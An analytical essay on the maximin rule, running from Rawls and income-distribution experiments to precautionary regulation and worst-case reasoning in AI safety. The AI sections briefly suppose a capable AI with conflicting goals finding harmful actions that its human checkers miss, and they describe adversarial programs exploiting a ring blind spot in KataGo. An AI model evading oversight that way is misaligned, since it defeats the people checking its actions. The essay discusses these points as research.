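In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls replied to his critics mainly by distinguishing the difference principle from the maximin rule, which they had confused. The difference principle is a standard for judging how a society distributes goods, while the maximin rule is advice for a person choosing under uncertainty. Rawls called them "two very different things" and said he would give reasons for the principle that did not depend on the rule.

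Rawls also answered the antibiotic example, saying that his principle applies to the large institutions of a society and not to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept", because a government that divides a health budget between the patients who would benefit most and the most hopelessly ill faces the doctor's problem with hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi was right that the number of people affected cannot by itself determine whether the principle applies. Rawls could have given a better answer, that he identified the worst-off by goods such as income and wealth and left serious illness aside. But then his theory gives little guidance on the health budget.

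In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), the last full statement of his theory, Rawls explained how far his argument depends on the maximin rule. He compared his principles with two rivals and still used the rule against one of them, a society that maximises average utility and guarantees nothing. He now gave the lack of probabilities a fairly minor role and rested the argument on the satisfactory minimum his principles secure and the intolerable lives the rival society could leave some people with.

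The other rival maximises average utility but guarantees everyone a decent minimum. It is hard to argue against this principle using maximin, because the guarantee removes the outcomes that nobody could accept. Rawls relied on reciprocity instead. Under the difference principle, people with fortunate talents or backgrounds gain only in ways that also help those with less, so the less fortunate have a reason to support the arrangement. He admitted that this comparison was less decisive. He also wrote that the difference principle does not require an extreme aversion to uncertainty, and that his own exposition in 1971 had encouraged readers to think it did.

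So the charge of extreme caution does not apply to much of the case for the difference principle. But under this defence, maximin supports only the weaker conclusion that a just society must not let anyone fall into an intolerable position, which many utilitarians would accept in practice.

### Choices behind a laboratory veil

The rival principle with a guaranteed minimum is also the one people tend to choose in experiments. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own share. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) describes the design in full and adds later experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland.

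Each group had five members. They read about four principles, took a test on them and practised with sets of incomes like the one summarised here. The averages assume that all five income classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
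| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximising the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's view, selects distribution 4, while maximising the average, which stood for Harsanyi's, selects distribution 1. The students could also maximise the average subject to a limit. This selects distribution 3 if the lowest income must be at least $14,000, and distribution 2 if the gap between richest and poorest can be at most $15,000.

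The students then discussed the principles as a group, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot without knowing which distributions were available. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted their principle. In most versions, the experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. If the students failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

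Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three in four chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or floor. At the three North American universities, the floors averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300, just above the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. In Poland they averaged $19,700.

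These results count against the prediction that people behind a veil will choose the difference principle. They are weaker evidence on whether maximin is rational in Rawls's special circumstances, because a student who drew the lowest class lost only some pocket money, not the chance of a tolerable life. They also don't refute Harsanyi, because his theory concerns average utility and the experiment offered average income. Someone who cares more about a dollar when poor than when rich could well prefer an income floor on grounds of average utility.

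Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the idea to an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with some fields much richer than others. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed the others were people. The participant decided whether the assistant would help those in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richest. Some participants knew their own field before deciding, and the rest learned it only afterwards.

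In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though with 239 participants the estimate was very uncertain. In the next three studies, the odds were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

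The researchers also moved people to a different field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off were moved to a rich field, where that choice would be against their own interests. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

Participants might help the worst-off out of caution or out of fairness, so their reasons matter. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. Participants explained their choices afterwards, so some explanations may be rationalisations. But the veil still raised support for the worst-off when participants knew that the others were programs, and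 fairness still accounted for more of the variation than attitudes to risk did. If fairness is the main motive, these choices are evidence about people's sense of justice and hardly bear on maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

The two experiments seem to disagree about how much people favour the worst-off, probably in large part because they offered different options. Most of the student groups had wanted a guaranteed floor, which Weidinger and colleagues did not offer.

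Researchers disagree about how much either result matters for ethics. Frohlich and Oppenheimer hold that philosophers cannot work out alone what impartial people would agree on, so a stable consensus reached under fair conditions has some moral authority. Weidinger and colleagues say that such evidence can inform a question about values but not settle it. Their view is safer, because people choosing behind a veil are free of one kind of bias but can still reason badly. The experiments do establish that a principle with a floor can win broad agreement, which is useful to anyone who has to govern by consent.

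### A precautionary principle for regulators

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's three conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under precautionary principles, governments should act against a serious threat before its likelihood is known. Critics often complain that these principles would forbid almost everything. Gardiner's version applies only when all of Rawls's conditions hold.

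Sunstein quotes Gardiner's opening example, in which option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would choose B, since the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner thought climate change had the same structure because nobody could give reliable probabilities for its costs, those costs might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the expense of cutting emissions.

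He added that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise a regulator could justify any measure by imagining a terrible enough result. The requirement is sensible, but it reintroduces probabilities, because calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely. Sunstein notices this puzzle and suggests that people may sometimes know that one outcome has only a trivial chance without being able to say much about the chances of others.

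### Four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin in this way, in what he sees as rising order of strength.

The mildest objection is that the argument is trivial, because a society should obviously remove an unknown risk of catastrophe if it has to give up almost nothing to do so. Real precautions rarely require so little. Rapid cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and could increase poverty, so Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care little about what they give up. He concludes that the condition about small gains is too strict to help with most real disputes, and that people should instead ask whether to follow maximin when doing so requires large sacrifices.

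Economists objected to Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow the rule. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one, while a second guarantees a bad life, but one at least slightly better than the terrible one. Maximin recommends the second option, a choice that no ordinary degree of caution could justify.

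Sunstein rejects this charge because risk aversion describes how a person treats known chances, and maximin is for cases where the chances are unknown. His answer succeeds only when nothing is known about the chances. If a regulator knows that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, plain maximin doesn't use that information, and the charge applies again. Maxmin expected utility would avoid the problem by using the 0.05% figure.

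A more radical objection is that there is no such thing as uncertainty without probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein grants that people's choices often imply such probabilities, but he says the same is true of his two Labradors when they react to strangers and mysterious noises, and that doesn't mean the probabilities have any basis. He sees no grounds on which anyone could decide whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

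This is a good answer to someone who claims that well-founded probabilities always exist. Savage's followers can reply that they claim only that a consistent chooser needs some probabilities, well founded or not, and the Labradors example is irrelevant to that claim. The two sides disagree about whether a rational person must follow Savage's axioms, as Savage and Ellsberg did.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators of food or workplaces have long records of similar cases, and even for a new danger they can often give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. Sometimes a range of outcomes is enough without any probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. Sunstein accepts that maximin therefore has few applications, but he thinks they may include a new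 technology or the early stage of a pandemic.

### What the caution costs

For those cases he proposes asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out as well as 10 or as badly as −5, and another as well as 15 or as badly as −6. Maximin selects the first. That is a poor choice if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor annoyance and 15 is much better than 10, but it may be a good one if the step is a matter of life and death. Hurwicz's rule, which weighs the best outcome against the worst, selects the riskier option once the best outcome gets more than a sixth of the weight, if the numbers are taken at face value.

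The test needs no probabilities, but it does need a scale on which the sizes of gains and losses can be compared. It also has to cover more than one danger at once. Sunstein imagines a society that faces several possible catastrophes of unknown likelihood and many lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, the society could spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to occur.

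AI is difficult for this test because both the possible losses and the possible gains are very large. Sunstein warns that eliminating its worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. When the losses might range from nothing to human extinction and the gains from nothing to trillions of dollars, comparing the ranges is not enough to decide what to do, and he thinks decision theory cannot supply the judgment that is needed. He leans towards caution himself, and considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting for more information would be imprudent, even at the risk of taking too many.

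## Worst-case reasoning about AI

People who work on AI safety often assume that things will go as badly as they can. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) set out several reasons for doing this and argued that researchers often confuse them, as he had just caught himself doing.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

One reason to consider the worst case is that an AI system may be optimising against its developers. If a capable system has goals that conflict with theirs, and ten clever people check every action it proposes, it will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss.

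Another reason for worst-case reasoning is that most of the possibilities are bad. The algorithm that trains an AI model isn't designed to produce a dangerous one, but it probably will if most of the models it could find are dangerous. If half of them were safe, the developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one, whereas an opponent who could choose the model would need only one dangerous option to make sure they didn't.

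Cryptographers design codes for the worst case, in which a spy reads every message, because a code that is secure then is also secure when nobody is listening.

Finally, effort may matter most in bad worlds. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of avoiding disaster, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research progresses. The slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same small advance raises *p* about 25 times as much in the middle as at either extreme. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore prepare for a worse world than they expect, and someone who thinks it nearly certain should prepare for a better one.

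Worst-case reasoning about AI resembles von Neumann's setting only when there is an opponent, and even then the two sides' interests may not be exactly opposed. Choosing where to put effort by how much it could help can conflict with maximin, because it means neglecting scenarios where no work would help, even if they are the worst ones.

The reasons for considering the worst case also call for different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If there is an opponent, the rarity of harmful actions is not reassuring, because the opponent is looking for them. The objector has to show that nobody is looking, or that there is nothing an opponent could find. If the worry is that most possibilities are bad, the answer is that the scenario is not far-fetched, and the two sides should argue about what proportion of the possibilities are bad. A cryptographer can agree that constant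 spying is unlikely and still want a general solution that covers it, unless assuming constant spying makes the problem impossible. A researcher deciding where to direct effort can also agree that a scenario is unlikely, but then has to show that work would make a large difference if it occurred.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is zero-sum. It normally has no draws, because the player who moves second gets compensation that includes half a point. One colour can therefore force a win, and a perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half of its games against anyone.

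Nobody knows how to play Go perfectly. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mainly by playing huge numbers of games against itself. Idealised versions of this method, called self-play, provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether self-play had found an optimal strategy in practice. They trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could find out how KataGo's network would respond in any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. An optimal strategy would keep its guarantee even against an opponent with this knowledge.

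Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo strong enough to beat the best humans, and it still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

It does this even though human amateurs easily beat it. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to recognize in time. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

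*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already added hand-picked ring positions to its training. The researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to resist. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

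| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and new attacks that worked against deep search took more computing to find. But most of the new adversaries won with variations on the ring that a human could easily have defended against. The 91% result came from a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

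Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely explores positions that neither copy would steer towards, so both can keep the same blind spot. Training against more varied opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) reports tests of such methods in another two-player game. These methods generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained attacker eventually beat the agents from every method more than half the time.

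KataGo's main training run had also moved to transformer models by September 2026, according to its training site. The earlier vision transformer result gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness.

The minimax theorem implies that an unexploitable strategy exists, but self-play can produce a program that beats every human champion yet is far from that strategy. Methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium have done well in poker and the board game Stratego, so the failure may be specific to self-play. The self-play result still means that an AI system's good average performance is weak evidence of safety when somebody is looking for the worst case.

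### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

A designer can also build worst-case reasoning into an AI agent to make it cautious about its own uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. The agent repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It weights each model by its probability of being true and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

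At each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold, β. If four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the agent keeps the top two when β is 0.8 and the top three when β is 0.9.

The agent then chooses the plan whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable model it has kept. This is maxmin expected utility with a definite method for choosing the set of distributions. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 under every model, while a new one is worth 0.9 under the top model, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. An agent with β at 0.8 considers only the top two models, so it tries the new action, whose worst case is 0.8. An agent with β at 0.9 also considers the third model and stays with the familiar action.

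Such an agent might never learn that something new is safe, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

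Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. The first is that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

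The second is about safety. For any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if β is close enough to 1. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

The proof uses an altered copy of the true world-model. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so if β is high enough, the copy stays in the set. Causing the event therefore has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

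The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the doctored model's initial weight. If *w* is one in a million, keeping this bound at 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Having the mentor choose every action for a long initial period could in effect raise *w*.

Both theorems assume that the agent's possible models of the world and of the mentor include the correct ones. The safety theorem also requires that a computer could recognise the event within set limits of time and memory, and it doesn't rule out a disaster caused by the mentor. With a realistic list of models, the calculations are far too large to carry out.

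Another drawback, which better computers would not remove, is that the safety theorem applies to beneficial unprecedented events as well as disasters. An agent cautious enough to avoid a new kind of accident may therefore also avoid a new kind of cure.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

An agent is part of the real world it is trying to model, so its hypotheses are unlikely to include a complete description of that world. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is meant for this situation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent judges each plan by the worst case that its hypotheses allow.

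In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on simulated two-armed slot machines.

In one experiment, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of a single pair of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. The comparison is weak because a Bayesian who considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

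Aryal and colleagues measured success by worst-case regret, although their agent follows maximin. Always pulling the second arm can fall short of the better arm by 0.3 a round, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that picked the second arm at random 62.5% of the time would have an expected shortfall of at most 0.19 a round. The maximin agent had lower worst-case regret than some of its rivals, but minimizing that regret was not its objective.

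Another experiment included a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with an estimate of that probability. Regret here is how much less expected reward an agent got over a whole run than an agent that knew everything about the world.

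| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution greatly helped an agent that would otherwise have been badly wrong, but it was no better than a correct estimate. In the mostly safe setting, it led to a large regret of 39.6, equivalent to about 99 pulls of the worse arm at a loss of 0.4 each. In return, the agent avoided a 1.5% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of about 15.

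The Bayesian agent's failure also depended on an extreme underestimate of the risk. The reported regrets imply that the trap went off on about one pull in a hundred. At that rate, once an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, that arm isn't worth the risk if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. An agent that started with an estimate of 10% would therefore have been cautious too. The results support worst-case reasoning mainly for designers who fear that their agent will be confidently wrong.

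### Whether to halt AI development

Some decisions about AI seem to call for maximin, because one of the possible outcomes is human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). No action can rule out extinction, since even a distant event in space could destroy the Earth without warning. Every option therefore has extinction as its worst case, and under maximin the best choice would be whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near, such as partying.

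Bostrom's alternative, called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He based the rule on how much is at stake. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, then cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims. Unlike maximin, it needs probabilities, or at least a judgment about which option is safer.

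Bostrom's objection applies to the choice between halting and continuing the development of advanced AI. In an invented example, extinction is worth 0, continuing safely 1 and halting safely 0.8.

| | AI would be safe | AI would be lethal, and a halt prevents it | AI would be lethal, and others build it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

If only the first two states are possible, the worst case is 0.8 for halting and 0 for continuing, so maximin favours halting. Adding the third state makes both worst cases 0, so maximin no longer favours either option.

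Comparing the second-worst results would break the tie in favour of halting, which has 0.8 against 0 for continuing. But suppose we also list a state in which safe AI would have prevented some other extinction, such as one from a pandemic. Continuing is then worth 1 in that state and halting 0. Each option now has two results of 0, and the next-worst result is 1 for continuing and 0.8 for halting, so the tie-break favours continuing. The recommendation therefore depends on which disasters we list, however unlikely they are.

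Using ranges of probability makes the comparison less fragile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is at most 0.6 if development continues and at most 0.2 if it halts. In the worst case, continuing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and halting has one of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so maxmin expected utility favours a halt.

If a halt is less reliable and its risk could be as high as 0.55, its worst case falls to 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the rule favours continuing. The recommendation changes once the upper limit for halting passes 0.5. Someone using maxipok with the same upper limits would still halt, because 0.55 is lower than the 0.6 for continuing and maxipok does not count the added benefits of AI. This assumes a temporary halt, because a permanent one might itself count as a loss of humanity's potential.

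The case for ignoring probabilities altogether rests on the claim that no one has estimates worth using. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI even though scientists don't agree on its probability. They write that most experts who warn of this risk call it unclear rather than high.

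Some experts do estimate probabilities. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*.

Such a number may still be poorly supported, and Sunstein could reply that Christiano has no record of similar cases to learn from. That is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but a weaker reason to use no numbers at all, because a government that calls a halt safer has already judged how likely the outcomes are.

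Forecasts like Christiano's also cover only what will happen on the present course, while the choice in the example depended just as much on the risk that would remain after a halt. That risk depends on whether other countries would join, whether anyone could detect secret projects and how long the halt would last. Evidence about these questions could narrow the range for halting even if experts never agree about the danger of AI itself. Without such evidence, a range wide enough to satisfy everyone might run from 0 to 1 for both options, which would make both worst cases 0 again.
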